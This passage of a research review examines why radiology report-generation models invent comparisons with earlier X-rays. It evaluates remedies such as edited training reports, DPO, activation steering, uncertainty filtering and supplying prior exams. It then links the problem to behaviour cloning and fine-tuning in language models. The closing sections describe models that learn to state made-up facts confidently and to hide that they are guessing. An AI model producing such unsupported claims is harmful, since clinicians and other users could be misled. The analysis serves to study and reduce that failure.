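Deleting single words also damaged some sentences. In one edited report, a sentence lost its verb along with "unchanged", leaving only "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours". In another report, a radiologist wrote that radiation treatment might have caused an abnormality but that a recurrence of cancer couldn't be excluded. GILBERT removed the possible explanation and the word "recurrence", leaving "however, of malignancy cannot be excluded".

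Ramesh and colleagues then used the edited reports to retrain CXR-RePaiR, the system that searches a library of radiologists' reports for the best match to an image. They tested it on 2,192 reports from which a radiologist and two medical students had removed the comparisons. In the best setting, which retrieves two sentences per image, training on the edited reports raised BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, from 0.2292 to 0.2351. This is a relative improvement of 2.57%, though they call it absolute. Scores rose slightly on all three measures in all four settings, but they reported no confidence intervals.

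The paper also says that the retrained system eliminates nearly all invented references to prior exams, but it supports this only with sample reports and gives no count. Even a count would be weak evidence about imitation by log loss, because this system copies its sentences from a library and will output fewer comparisons if the library contains fewer.

### Deleting whole sentences

Quigley and colleagues ran a better test of the explanation with RadTex, a model that composes its own text and learns by log loss. They deleted every training sentence that contained "prior" or "compar" and retrained the model from scratch. When trained on the original text, the model had referred to a prior exam in 43.0% of its reports. Training on the filtered text reduced these references by 99.8%, which would leave them in about four of the 5,159 test reports.

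The same search terms were used to choose which sentences to delete and to measure the result, so the test shows only that the model stopped using phrases that were no longer in its training text. In a sample report, the final model still describes the contours of the central chest as "stable in appearance" and mentions a "residual" effusion. The filter missed this wording, so the model's comparisons matched what was left in its training text, which supports the averaging account.

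The filter also had a small benefit. Quigley and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could detect nine conditions from RadTex's learned image features. Its AUROC was 79.3 out of 100 with the filter and 78.7 without it. We would expect this if sentences about an unseen film are mostly noise for a network learning to read the current one.

But clinical F1, which measures how well the generated reports agree with the radiologists' reports about which conditions are present, fell by 4.0%. Deleting a whole sentence removes its findings too. For example, Ramesh and colleagues print a MIMIC-CXR report in which an opacity at the base of the right lung has increased since the prior radiograph, "consistent with pneumonia". The filter would delete the mention of pneumonia along with the comparison. Quigley and colleagues suggest rewriting such sentences instead.

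Later developers used stronger language models for the rewriting. LLM-RG4 was trained on repeatedly rewritten reports, and a classifier flagged unsupported content in only 1.5% of its output. Among the models Park and colleagues compared on MIMIC-CXR, their phrase-based system scored best at detecting conditions but worst at matching the radiologists' wording, as measured by BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L.

A rewriting model still needs careful instructions. The prompt in *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (2025) lists words to eliminate, including "stable", "new" and "worse". It also lists "elevate", but a radiologist can see on a single film that one side of the diaphragm is elevated, so a language model that followed the list literally would delete a legitimate finding.

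### Training on pairs of reports

Editing the text and retraining is expensive for a large model that already works. Banerjee and colleagues instead applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to a trained model. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one not.

To make the pairs, they selected about 20,000 MIMIC-CXR reports containing "compar" and had GPT-4 edit them line by line. GPT-4 kept lines that it judged free of comparisons. It rewrote lines that contained a comparison but also described the current image, so "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". It marked a line for deletion if nothing would be left without the comparison, as in "Cardiac size is unchanged". In each pair, the edited report was the preferred response and the original was the dispreferred one. This gave 19,806 usable pairs.

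Write π for the model in training, π₀ for the original model, x for the input, y⁺ for the preferred report and y⁻ for the dispreferred one. The DPO loss is

−log σ( β [log π(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁺|x)] − β [log π(y⁻|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and β, set to 0.1 here, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the model. The first square bracket measures how much more likely the edited report has become since the start of training, and the second does the same for the original report. At the start both are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the edited report and halves that of the original, the loss falls to 0.626.

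Log loss is lowest when the model makes comparisons as often as they appear in the training text. The DPO loss instead keeps falling as the dispreferred report becomes less likely relative to the preferred one, so it doesn't train the model toward any particular frequency of comparisons.

Most lines are the same in both reports, and Banerjee and colleagues worried that DPO would penalise good lines just because they appeared in the dispreferred report. They therefore also tried a weighted loss, which replaces each log π(y|x) with

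Σ wᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is a piece of the report, and its weight wᵢ is 1 if it belongs to a line that GPT-4 rewrote or deleted, and γ otherwise. Setting γ to 1 gives the standard loss, and setting it to 0 ignores the unedited lines. The risk to good lines may be smaller than the researchers feared, because an unedited line appears in both halves of the formula with opposite signs. Its contributions cancel exactly if the preceding text is the same in both reports, and otherwise probably cancel in part.

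The table compares the original model with three DPO versions and one version that was fine-tuned in the ordinary way, or further trained by log loss, on only the edited reports. The word list is the one with 43 fragments, and the readers were a radiologist and a radiology resident.

| Version | Lines with a comparison per report (word list, 1,383 reports) | Lines with a comparison per report (readers, 33 reports) | Reports with a major error (readers, 33 reports) |
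|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.34 | 0.97 | 64% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.97 | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 70% |

DPO cut the number of lines with comparisons by 69% to 79%. The version that made the fewest comparisons also made the most major errors, meaning discrepancies with the radiologist's report that would probably affect patient care. The difference from the original model was only seven reports out of 33, so some of it could be chance. But this version's RadGraph-F1 also fell from 0.2005 to 0.1746 on the full test set, a statistically significant drop, so the loss of accuracy is probably real.

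It is less clear that the weighting caused this. A γ of 0.5 lies between the other two settings, yet it produced the fewest comparisons and the most errors. Banerjee and colleagues saved several snapshots of each version during training and tested the one with the best average rank on comparisons and accuracy. The γ = 0.5 snapshot may have come from a point in training when the model happened to make fewer comparisons and more errors.

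A later preference method shows that a report can lose its comparisons without becoming more useful. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the radiologist described a new feeding tube and unchanged, massive abnormalities in both lungs. The original model's report was full of comparisons. After preference training, the report was one line giving the position of a breathing tube. The paper presents this as a gain in clinical detail, but the line doesn't mention the lungs. The paper doesn't report how often the model invented comparisons.

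### Why fine-tuning on edited reports changed so little

The ordinary fine-tuning result seems to contradict the explanation. Banerjee and colleagues trained their model on reports that GPT-4 had edited, and it still invented comparisons almost as often (1.28 lines per report, down from 1.34). They concluded that better data alone can't solve the problem and that the DPO loss is necessary. But Quigley and colleagues changed only the data and nearly eliminated the phrases they targeted.

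The difference is probably in how clean the data were. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references to prior exams. Editing reduced the number of lines with comparisons, as counted by the word list, from 58,512 to 23,169 across 19,806 training reports, or from 2.95 per report to 1.17. The team had chosen reports for their many comparisons, so even the edited reports contained nearly as many as the original model wrote. A model that imitated them faithfully would write about 1.17 such lines per report, close to the fine-tuned model's 1.28.

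GPT-4 missed some comparisons. It left 10,583 lines with a listed word unchanged because it judged them free of comparisons, and another 12,586 lines still had a listed word after it rewrote them. In one case it removed "compared to prior chest radiograph" but kept "increased opacity". The word list counts some harmless uses, so the true number of remaining comparisons is lower, but the list would overcount comparisons in the model's output in much the same way. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) warn users of *ReXPref-Prior*, the public release of the edited reports, that some references remain and that GPT-4 occasionally deleted other information or introduced unrealistic wording.

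This also explains why DPO worked with the same imperfect edits. A comparison that GPT-4 missed appears in both reports of a pair, so the DPO loss does little to teach the model to write it. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the edited report and teaches the model to reproduce any comparisons left in it.

The close match between 1.17 and 1.28 could still be partly a coincidence. The radiologists' reports in the test set averaged 3.43 lines with comparisons, while the original model's reports averaged only 1.34, so this model doesn't always reproduce the human rate.

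The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, may also have contributed. Banerjee and colleagues used a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every version. Rates this low are common in DPO but may be too low for ordinary fine-tuning to undo an established habit. Still, ordinary fine-tuning at this rate raised RadGraph-F1 from 0.2005 to 0.2604, the best score of any version. A model that moved that far towards the new reports could presumably have learned to make fewer comparisons if the reports had contained fewer.

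Repeating the fine-tuning on thoroughly cleaned reports, with everything else unchanged, would settle the question. Applying DPO to the fine-tuned model would also be worth trying, because fine-tuning improved accuracy and DPO reduced comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test this combination because they started every version from the original model.

### Steering the model's activations

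Li and colleagues tried to suppress comparisons without retraining the model, using a method called activation steering. Each layer of a network represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, or vector, to these activations while the model writes, to push its output towards or away from some property.

To find a vector for comparisons, they ran two versions of each report through the model, the original and one with its comparisons removed, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The simplest approach is to average these differences over many pairs, but the average may also contain information about disease. Comparisons tend to appear with particular findings, so pushing the model away from comparisons can push it away from those findings too.

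Li and colleagues therefore had a language model sort the findings into classes such as improved, worsened and unchanged. For each class, they calculated the main direction in which the activations differed. They then used QR decomposition to turn these directions into vectors at right angles to each other, and averaged the results. They expected the medical content to cancel out because it varies between classes, and the habit of comparing to remain because all classes share it.

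The steering formula is

h′ = ‖h‖ · norm(h/‖h‖ + λv)

where h is the original activation vector, ‖h‖ is its length, v is the comparison vector and norm rescales a vector to length one. A negative λ pushes the model away from comparisons, and the rescaling keeps the activations at their usual size.

The mathematics doesn't guarantee the separation that Li and colleagues describe. QR decomposition puts the class vectors at right angles to one another, but not necessarily to the directions that represent disease. It also removes the part of each vector that is shared with earlier ones, which is the part the method is meant to keep. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the vector works.

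On 1,000 MIMIC-CXR cases, the best setting lowered BiomedGPT's average classifier score for references to the past by about 20%, from 0.2373 to 0.1889. The number of sentences with a cue word fell by 26%, but cue phrases' share of the text barely changed (from 0.81% to 0.79%). If these counts are right, there may be fewer such sentences simply because the reports became shorter.

The sample reports are consistent with this. In one, BiomedGPT originally described a moderate-to-large effusion that had increased, a severely enlarged heart and the leads of a pacemaker. With steering, the whole report was "mild pulmonary edema with bilateral pleural effusions", which left out the invented comparisons but also the enlarged heart and the pacemaker. In another case, the radiologist had found a mass that might be cancer. The model missed it both with and without steering, and the steered report mentioned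 only small effusions.

Li and colleagues nevertheless report that clinical F1 rose from 0.2242 to 0.3208, and conclude that suppressing comparisons improved accuracy. That conclusion is open to doubt because most of the gain also appeared in a setting with no measurable suppression. When they added the vector to the model's input as an extra token, clinical F1 rose to 0.2950, while the classifier score and the share of cue words stayed the same to four decimal places. These identical scores also suggest that the reports barely changed, in which case the higher F1 may come from how the researchers calculated it.

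Li and colleagues also examined attention maps, which show the parts of the image that the model weights most heavily as it writes a word. For "endotracheal", the model focused on the windpipe. For "unchanged" and "stable", its attention was spread out or fell on the background and on medical devices. They see this as a failure to use the image, with the model following language habits instead of the visual evidence. But no part of a single film shows whether the heart has changed, so better attention wouldn't help. The focus on devices would fit a model that uses tubes as a cue for comparisons, though a few example maps can't establish that.

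The method didn't work on the other two models on MIMIC-CXR. On a smaller model, it raised the classifier score slightly, from 0.2703 to at least 0.2887. On LLaVA-Med, it changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues attribute this to LLaVA-Med's design, which feeds the image in once at the start instead of at every layer. A simpler explanation is that LLaVA-Med's reports had little to suppress. Even without steering, they contained no cue words and had a classifier score of only 0.05.

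Other studies also suggest that steering is unreliable. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, broke MAIRA-2's activations down into 16,384 features and had GPT-4o describe what each one responded to. They then tested whether a language model could use each description to predict when the feature would be active. Descriptions of features about chest tubes reached an F1 of up to 0.96, but those that mentioned comparison with prior imaging scored between 0.40 and 0.50, no better than guessing. Comparisons are so common in these reports that GPT-4o may have fallen back on that description when it found no clearer pattern, so a comparison feature could still exist. Steering with the clearest features had mixed success.

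*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found signals of hallucination inside medical language models, but steering with those signals didn't reduce hallucination. Comparisons may be easier to suppress than false statements in general because they have recognisable wording. But steering can at most remove the wording, because the activations contain no record of an earlier film that the model never received.

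### Withholding uncertain reports

A hospital could also leave the model as it is and discard the reports that are most likely to be wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, identify these reports by having the model write about the same image several times. For each image they took one report to evaluate and ten more samples. The report's uncertainty is its average disagreement with the samples:

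U = (1/T) Σ (1 − F(r, rₜ))

where r is the report, rₜ is one of the T samples and F is GREEN, an automatic score that compares the findings in two reports.

With a model called RaDialog, discarding the most uncertain 20% of reports raised the average accuracy of the rest by 10%. The remaining reports also referred to prior exams less often, as measured by the same list of 43 word fragments, whereas discarding reports at random made no difference. Wang and colleagues show the decrease in references only in a graph.

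The averaging account suggests why this works and where it will fail. In the earlier effusion example, two samples would choose the same option only 28% of the time, so the disagreement would be easy to see. But if the model gives "unchanged" a 95% probability for a patient with several tubes, usually at least nine of the ten samples will contain the same invented comparison, and the report will look reliable. The samples' agreement doesn't confirm the comparison, because all ten come from one film.

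Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they scored individual sentences. The sentence with the highest uncertainty was the least accurate in its report 82.9% of the time, but the sentence with the lowest uncertainty was the most accurate only 59.1% of the time. They attribute the lower figure to false statements that the model makes confidently. The method also can't detect when an otherwise accurate report leaves out an important finding.

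A newer method, *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026), aims to control the risk of error among accepted reports. Its test on MIMIC-CXR evaluates each report on 14 medical conditions, not on whether they have changed, so the risk control would not cover invented comparisons.

### What is lost with the comparisons

An editor that works only on text can delete "heart size is stable" but can't replace it with the heart's actual size. GPT-4 marked 11,468 of the 107,237 lines in the DPO training reports for deletion because they contained no usable information about the current image. A model trained on the edited reports may learn to leave out the heart where the radiologist would have mentioned it. To teach the model to describe the heart instead, someone would have to look at the images again.

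Editing can also remove the reasons for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in place. Ramesh and colleagues give the example of a report in which opacities in the right lung had "slightly worsened" and were suspicious for infection. Their hand-edited version removes the worsening but keeps the suspicion. The radiologist may have suspected infection partly because the opacities had grown, and the model still has to predict that suspicion from one film. A word search or comparison classifier would not detect this dependence on the prior exam. Editing therefore reduces I(Y;Z|X), the information about the report that only the prior exam supplies, but doesn't bring it to zero.

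Li and colleagues object that a model trained on edited reports can no longer describe real changes when a hospital supplies earlier films. They present steering as better because a developer can switch it off. The objection applies only if a developer removes every comparison from the training data, which LLM-RG4's developers did not do.

None of these methods teaches a model what it is missing. A model that has stopped writing "unchanged" has a safer style, but its report looks the same whether the patient has ten earlier films or none. A doctor may take the absence of any comparison to mean that nothing important has changed. The hospital's software records which images it sends to the model, so a developer could have the software add "no earlier images supplied" to the report without training the model.

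## Giving the model the earlier exam

The most direct remedy is to give the model the earlier exam that the radiologist had. This also tests whether models invent comparisons because their training input leaves out that exam. If so, a model trained with earlier exams should learn to make comparisons only when it has one. Two teams have checked this by training one version of a model with earlier exams and another without, then testing both without them.

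### Training with the exam and testing without it

The full MAIRA-2 model receives the current images, the indication, the previous frontal image with its report, and the comparison section of the current report. *MAIRA-2* compares it with versions that lack the prior exam, the comparison section or both, either only at test time or during training as well. The paper tests every version on the same 2,181 MIMIC-CXR cases, all of which had a prior exam in the dataset. Llama3-70B judged whether each generated findings section made a comparison, and it had been 98% accurate at this in a check on 100 MIMIC-CXR reports.

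The diagnosis score in the table is an average F1 over 14 conditions, out of 100.

| Inputs in training | Inputs at test time | Reports with a comparison | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior exam and comparison section | Both | 85.6% | 43.7 |
| Neither | Neither | 75.8% | 39.3 |
| Prior exam and comparison section | Neither | 38.6% | 35.8 |
| Prior exam and comparison section | Comparison section only | 72.9% | 39.2 |
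| Prior exam and comparison section | Prior exam only | 71.2% | 39.9 |
| Comparison section only | Comparison section only | 82.8% | 40.0 |

The versions with rates of 75.8% and 38.6% received the same inputs at test time and differed only in their training. The one trained with earlier exams made comparisons in about half as many reports.

The developers compare the 75.8% with a background rate of 75% in the dataset. The radiologists' rate on these cases was 91.8%, presumably because every patient had an earlier film. A model given only the current exam can't detect that all the test patients are follow-ups, so the averaging account predicts a rate near the usual one for similar images, not near 91.8%. The match with 75% is probably partly luck, since the model also trained on reports from other hospitals and could pick up cues such as tubes.

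When MAIRA-2 received the comparison section without the earlier exam, it still made comparisons in 72.9% of its reports, all of them invented. Its developers suggest that the comparison section determines whether the model writes about change, and that the model needs the earlier image to describe the change correctly.

Their scores support the first half of this better than the second. ROUGE-L, a score for wording, fell from 38.4 to 29.8 when they withheld the comparison section at test time, but only to 37.9 when they withheld the prior exam. The diagnosis score fell by about the same amount either way, and neither score measures whether the model gets the direction of a change right. A hospital that sends the model the text of the comparison section without the earlier film risks prompting it to make a comparison it has no image to support.

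The developers repeated the experiment with side views, another kind of privileged information. Among 1,116 test cases that had a side view, the radiologists mentioned it in 35.6% of their findings sections. A version trained without the side image or the technique section, which lists the views taken, mentioned a side view in 36.1% of its reports. A version trained with both mentioned one in only 5.1% when the developers withheld them. The 36.1% supports the averaging account more strongly than the 75.8% does, because it nearly matches the radiologists' rate on the same cases.

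Kang and colleagues ran a similar test with MedGemma-4B, using reports from MIMIC-CXR and a Stanford dataset. They trained one version on single images and another on images plus whatever else was available for each patient, including extra views, the indication, the technique section and up to two earlier exams. When a patient had earlier exams, they prompted the model to compare the images and note any changes. They used a different prompt for patients without earlier exams.

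They then gave both versions only single images and searched the output for 33 words and phrases that suggest a comparison. The share of findings sections containing at least one of these fell from 22.9% (611 of 2,668) to 10.7% (285). The share of impressions fell from 43.8% (1,734 of 3,955) to 25.8% (1,021).

The second version was trained on several extra inputs, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prior exam. Its baseline rates are also much lower than MAIRA-2's 75.8%. The counting methods differ, and a language model had already rewritten the training reports into a fixed structure, which may have removed some comparisons.

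### What an empty slot teaches

Both teams still trained their models to predict the radiologist's words, without changing the objective to discourage comparisons, but the input now showed whether there was an earlier exam. A model trained on both kinds of case learns p(y|x,s) instead of p(y|x), where s is the input slot that holds either the prior exam or nothing. It learns what radiologists write about such a pair of exams when the slot is full, and what they wrote about patients with no earlier exam on file when it is empty.

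If we assume that only a radiologist who saw an earlier exam makes a comparison, the probability of a comparison when the slot is empty is

P(comparison | x, empty) = P(saw an exam | x, empty) × P(comparison | x, empty, saw an exam)

In the earlier effusion example, 80 of every 100 radiologists had a prior exam, and all 80 made a comparison. Suppose the dataset contains that exam for 60 of them. The slot is then empty in 40 cases. In 20 of these, the radiologist made a comparison with an exam that the dataset lacks, and in the other 20, the radiologist had no prior exam. Half of the reports with an empty slot therefore contain a comparison, so a model that samples its phrases will make one for 50% of patients whose slot is empty, down from 80% for a model trained without the slot.

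If the two films together determine the radiologist's phrase, this change lowers the average log loss from 1.91 bits to 0.70. The remaining loss comes entirely from cases where the earlier-exam slot is empty.

Greedy decoding makes the improvement look larger. Without the slot, the most likely phrase is "unchanged", at 40%, so a greedy model writes it for every patient. With an empty slot, "unchanged" drops to 25% and "no comparison" rises to 50%, so the greedy model makes no comparisons. Real reports cover many findings, and the model could make a comparison for any of them, so we shouldn't expect comparisons to disappear completely. But Kang and colleagues used greedy decoding, and some of their improvement may come from findings where "no comparison" became slightly more likely than "unchanged".

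In training, a patient with an empty slot is less likely to have a long history at that hospital. In the tests, the researchers intervened by emptying the slot themselves, so the empty slot gives no information about the patient. The model can't distinguish the two cases. This does no harm for comparison claims, because the model should avoid making them whenever it has no earlier exam, whatever the reason.

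Training with the earlier exam may make the model worse when that exam is missing. MAIRA-2's diagnosis score was 35.8 when its developers withheld both inputs at test time, while a version trained without them scored 39.3. The model may have come to depend on the earlier report. It may also have learned that patients without an earlier exam tend to be healthier, and so reported less disease in long-term cases whose earlier exams were withheld. Kang and colleagues found no consistent drop. On their main test set, training with the extra inputs raised the single-image diagnosis score from 40.2 to 40.6 for findings and lowered it from 52.7 to 51.6 for impressions.

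### Why some comparisons remain

A model that had learned to compare only when it had an earlier exam would have scored close to zero in these tests. The rates of 38.6%, 10.7% and 25.8% are well above that, and the formula above suggests this is because the radiologist may have had an earlier exam even when the slot is empty.

In MIMIC-CXR, the radiologist often had an earlier exam that the dataset lacks. This is why Wang and colleagues, who built LLM-RG4, found comparisons in 39.9% of the training reports with one view and no earlier exam on file. Only 1.2% of those reports mentioned a side view. MAIRA-2's rates without the relevant inputs were 38.6% for comparisons and 5.1% for side views. The numbers come from different samples and different detectors, so the similarity between 39.9% and 38.6% may be a coincidence. But we would expect comparisons to be more common than mentions of a side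 view, because when the dataset has no side view, usually none was taken, and the model can learn this.

MAIRA-2's other training data made the slot for the prior exam even less informative. About half of its training samples came from a private collection of US reports that includes no earlier exams, although some of those reports make comparisons. In one example from that collection, the study information stated there was no comparison, yet the model described the patient's aorta as "unchanged".

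Another example from the same collection is harder to classify. The indication included a previous pneumothorax (air around the lung), and the model wrote that it had cleared. This counts as an invented comparison because the model had no earlier image, but the claim had some basis in the indication and the current film, which could show that the air was gone.

Some of the remaining comparisons in the MedGemma test are probably false positives. The word list that Kang and colleagues used includes "increased" and "developed", which can describe a single film. It also leaves out "again", "remains" and "similar", so it misses some real comparisons. These errors affect both versions of the model and are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

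A developer could deal with the rest by cleaning the report text only where the input has no earlier exam, as Wang and colleagues did for LLM-RG4. A developer could also label each training case with one of three states: no earlier exam exists, one exists but the model isn't given it, or the model is given it. The report's comparison section is often enough to tell the first two apart.

### Getting the direction of change right

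A model that receives the earlier exam can compare the two exams, but it can still get the comparison wrong. *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) measured this for seven models on 1,755 follow-up cases from MIMIC-CXR. A language model labeled each statement about change in the radiologists' and generated reports as "no change", "improved" or "worsened". The table gives the F1 score for each label, out of 100. Leaving out a finding that the radiologist had compared counted as an error.

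| Model | Prior exam supplied | No change | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | None | 54.5 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| MedVersa | None | 52.2 | 12.0 | 17.3 |
| L_R2Gen | Image and report | 59.3 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| MLRG | Image and report | 57.7 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| HC-LLM | Image and report | 62.2 | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| MAIRA-2 | Image and report | 67.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Libra | Image | 66.5 | 22.4 | 24.3 |

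The two models without a prior exam still scored over 50 on "no change". MedVersa, one of these two, scored 17.3 on findings that had worsened, while MLRG, which had both the earlier image and its report, scored 18.2. MAIRA-2 scored highest on worsened findings, but it was less than eight points ahead of MedVersa.

These models differ in much more than their inputs, so the closest thing to a controlled comparison is between R2Gen and L_R2Gen, a version extended to use the patient's history. Adding the prior exam raised the scores for "no change" and "improved" by about five points each, but the score for "worsened" fell slightly.

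The frequencies in the training reports probably explain part of this. Of the statements about change that the team labelled in MIMIC-CXR, 59% reported no change, 10% an improvement and 11% a deterioration. Most of the rest concerned the position of tubes and other devices. At those rates, a program that named every finding the radiologist had compared and always called it unchanged would score about 85 on "no change", well above any of the seven models, and zero on improvement and deterioration.

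In the study by Işık and Eren, a classifier given both films could usually tell a new effusion from an old one, while a classifier given only the latest film did no better than chance. But a model can still be uncertain with both films. If it assigns 45% to "unchanged", 35% to "worse" and 20% to "better", greedy decoding will write "unchanged", and the report will call the finding stable even though it has probably changed.

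Labelling errors also lower the scores somewhat. On reports that physicians had labelled by hand, the language model scored 87.1 for "improved" but 72.2 for "worsened", in part because it sometimes failed to count a new finding as a deterioration. This error is probably too small to explain scores below 25, and the scores for "improved" are just as low even though the labelling there was better.

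### Choosing among several earlier exams

A patient who has been in hospital for weeks may have a dozen earlier films, and the latest isn't always the most useful. An old film can show that a scar is long-standing, while comparing the new film with last week's shows what has appeared since. *TALON* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a model that takes up to five earlier images, along with text from the most recent report. The model gives each earlier image one weight for how well it supports saying that a finding is stable and another for how well it supports saying that it has changed.

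Their tests suggest that the model gains little from the extra films. In 1,920 test cases with at least five earlier exams, the same trained model's F1 for 14 conditions was 0.548 with only the latest exam, 0.549 with the latest three, and 0.553 with the latest five.

Sun and colleagues also tested the weights directly, on the full test set. The learned weights gave an F1 of 0.525, equal weights for every earlier exam gave 0.523, and shuffling the learned weights among the exams gave 0.524. They take these results as support for selecting among exams, but it seems more natural to conclude that the selection hardly matters, at least for this score.

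They also report that TALON's lead over PriorRG, a system that uses one prior exam, grows with the length of the patient's history. For patients with five or more earlier exams, TALON scores 0.553 and PriorRG 0.525. But TALON still scores 0.548 for the same patients when given only the latest exam, so the older exams account for less than a fifth of its lead.

The previous report seems to matter about as much as all the earlier images. Its text reaches TALON by two routes, and removing one of them lowered F1 from 0.525 to 0.512. Removing the contribution of the earlier images lowered F1 to 0.514.

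These scores check which conditions a report mentions, not whether they have changed, so TALON may be better at describing change than its scores suggest. In one example, PriorRG described a patchy area at the base of the right lung as "new" and possibly pneumonia. The radiologist had attributed it to scarring and a slight collapse of the lung. TALON, with films going back almost four years, also reported scarring or collapse and called the raised diaphragm on that side persistent. A single example can't show how often the older films help in this way.

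### Systems that accept earlier exams in 2026

Commercial developers now routinely build report-writing systems that take earlier exams as input. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Harrison.ai that drafts reports from images, prior exams and clinical context. It covers mammograms and X-rays of most of the body. The company trained it on about 6.5 million studies, and some of the training conversations include requests to compare a study with an earlier one. No regulator has cleared the model for clinical use.

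This is the company's own account of its product. Its main results are from a mock radiology examination, clinical questions and general scores for generated reports, none of which measures comparison claims separately. Mall and colleagues also cite an outside study of the previous version, Harrison.Rad 1, in which radiologists at three institutions compared several models. Harrison.Rad 1 had a hallucination rate of 5.7%, against 10.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 and 19.3% for MAIRA-2. These rates aren't specific to comparisons and don't show whether access to prior exams explains the differences.

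An academic test better shows how such reports look to a reader who can check them. In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist graded reports on 100 MIMIC-CXR cases without knowing who had written them. The radiologist also saw any prior image and report, and so could spot false claims about change.

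The radiologist judged that 81% of the human reports needed at most minor edits, compared with 56% of those from the large general-purpose model Qwen3.5, 50% from the team's own model ARIVE, and 40% from PriorRG. PriorRG came last even though it is designed around the prior exam, but the grades cover every kind of error and come from one reader.

The printed samples include mistakes about what had changed since the earlier exam. In one case, Qwen3.5 correctly noted that the patient had received a breathing tube since then, which suggests that it had some information about that exam. But it also wrote that a catheter was no longer visible, when it was still in place, and that an opacity had progressed significantly, when the radiologist had found it unchanged and probably chronic. PriorRG left out the opacity. In another case, PriorRG correctly reported that a build-up of fluid in the lungs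 was new, while ARIVE mentioned the fluid without saying that it was new.

ARIVE writes out its reasoning before the report, so Huang and colleagues could use a language model to check the reports against the reasoning. The reasoning fully supported 572 of the 597 claims in the reports, partly supported 23 and contradicted two. Of the 23 partly supported claims, 14 had mismatches in timing, more than in certainty, location and shape combined.

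## What the case implies for training AI systems on human demonstrations

Report-writing models invent fewer comparisons with earlier exams when their input shows whether one exists. Most systems trained on human demonstrations have no such input, because nobody has listed what the humans knew. Whether the radiology case applies to those systems depends on which lesson we draw from it.

The proposed lesson is that if demonstrators act on facts the learner can't see, imitation teaches the learner to act as if it saw them, and more accurate imitation doesn't fix this. A learner with the lowest possible log loss in effect guesses the missing facts, choosing each possibility as often as it occurred in similar cases. It then does what an informed person would have done if the guess were right.

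This applies only to facts that the learner can't work out from its input and that affect whether its output is right, so it doesn't apply to habits of wording. Better imitation can also make the learner more accurate about what it can see. A model that becomes better at finding effusions will write more accurate reports, but it will have no more evidence than before when it writes "unchanged".

### The same argument for language models

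Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) applies the argument to language models. Gao imagines a demonstrator who has more common sense than the model and so seldom needs to ask clarifying questions. The demonstrations therefore contain few such questions, and the model learns to ask just as seldom, although it needs the answers more often. In a footnote, Gao bases the argument on the same averaging formula that applies to X-ray reports.

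Gao worries most that this fails silently. A developer can try to supply everything the demonstrator knew, but if something is missing, the model will guess at it and give no sign that it is guessing. The opposite mismatch is less dangerous. A model that has more information than its demonstrator will gather facts it doesn't need, then discard them to reach the same decision as the human.

Gao also extends the argument to differences in ability. Suppose a person and a model see the same sum and can use a calculator for a small penalty. If the person is better at mental arithmetic, the model will learn to use the calculator too rarely, even though nothing was hidden from it.

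John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument in a 2023 lecture about fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general language model into an assistant. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared the facts a model has already learned to a graph, and fine-tuning to learning how to read answers off it. If the training data include a question about the genre of Star Wars and the model already knows the answer, it learns to answer correctly. If they include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the model hasn't learned the answer, "Solo", it learns to answer without knowing. Training it to say it doesn't know something it does know teaches it to withhold information.

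Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. When the task is to summarise a supplied text, the model has the same information the writer had. Goldberg also notes that a model trained on an unfamiliar answer may just memorise it, which is harmless. Training does harm if the model generalises from the answer, because it then learns to make things up.

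In comments below Goldberg's essay, readers raised two objections. One was that fine-tuning usually changes the whole network, so it may add "Solo" to the stored facts rather than teach the model to guess. The other was that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, found less hallucination after supervised fine-tuning than either before it or after reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that supervised fine-tuning's advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. In 2023 the argument was mostly a conjecture, and researchers tested it over the next three years.

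### Experiments with unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, began by measuring what Google's PaLM 2-S knew. They asked it each factual question 170 times, with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

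When all the training facts were unknown to the model, test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best point in training to 25.8% by the end. On facts the model had reliably known before, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. When the model had sometimes known the training facts, overall accuracy barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.2%. The damage also spread to unrelated subjects, so training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

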